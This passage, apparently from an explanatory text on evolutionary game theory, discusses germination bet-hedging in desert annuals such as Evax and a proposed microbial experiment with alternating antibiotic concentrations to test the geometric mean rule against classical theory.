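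Whether complete germination is stable also depends on how researchers record failure. Cuello and colleagues treat a failed year as a yield of half a seed per seedling. If the yield were zero and failures struck all seedlings at once, complete germination could never be stable, however rare the failures. With a yield of half a seed, failures rule it out only if they are common enough. In *Evax*, a dormant seed's payoff in a failed year is then at least 7.7 times that of a germinating one, so failures in 13 per cent of years are enough on their own to rule out complete germination.

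A small mismatch with the predicted best reply is weak evidence against the theory, because we should not expect an exact match even if the model is perfect. In Cohen's example, a type that germinates 51 per cent of its seeds instead of the best 46 per cent loses only about 0.4 per cent a year, while each year's weather raises or lowers its numbers relative to the best type by about 9 per cent. The expected loss would take about 1,900 years to exceed twice its standard error.

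### A proposed test with microbes

Microbes avoid some of these problems because an experimenter can set the conditions and observe many generations. Stollmeier and Nagler proposed growing two competing strains while a condition such as drug concentration alternates between c + A and c − A. The average c stays fixed, and the experimenter raises the amplitude A from one trial to the next. As A grows, the proportions at which the strains coexist should shift, and in some games they should jump. They expect the strongest effect when conditions change about as fast as the organisms reproduce.

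Antibiotic treatment is one suggested setting. Some bacteria break an antibiotic down, which also protects sensitive bacteria nearby. Earlier experiments found that the two strains coexist, as in a Hawk-Dove game, at a constant concentration too high for the sensitive strain to survive alone. Taking one dose a day exposes the bacteria to a fluctuating concentration, whereas a continuous infusion keeps it steady.

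A shift in the strains' shares would not by itself confirm the geometric mean rule. Suppose a strain grows by a factor of 2 at the middle concentration, 2.2 at the low one and 0.8 at the high one. Alternating between low and high leaves the average concentration unchanged but lowers the strain's arithmetic mean growth factor from 2 to 1.5, so the classical theory would also predict a change. The experimenter would have to measure both strains' growth at each concentration and in several mixtures, calculate the shares each theory predicts, and choose concentrations where the predictions differ. Stollmeier and Nagler acknowledge that quantitative predictions would require much more specific models of the organisms.

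Their test also concerns two pure types, each with a fixed behaviour. Testing for a strong mixed equilibrium would require strains that randomise with different probabilities. The strain with the predicted equilibrium probability should resist invasion by rare strains with higher or lower probabilities, including pure types.
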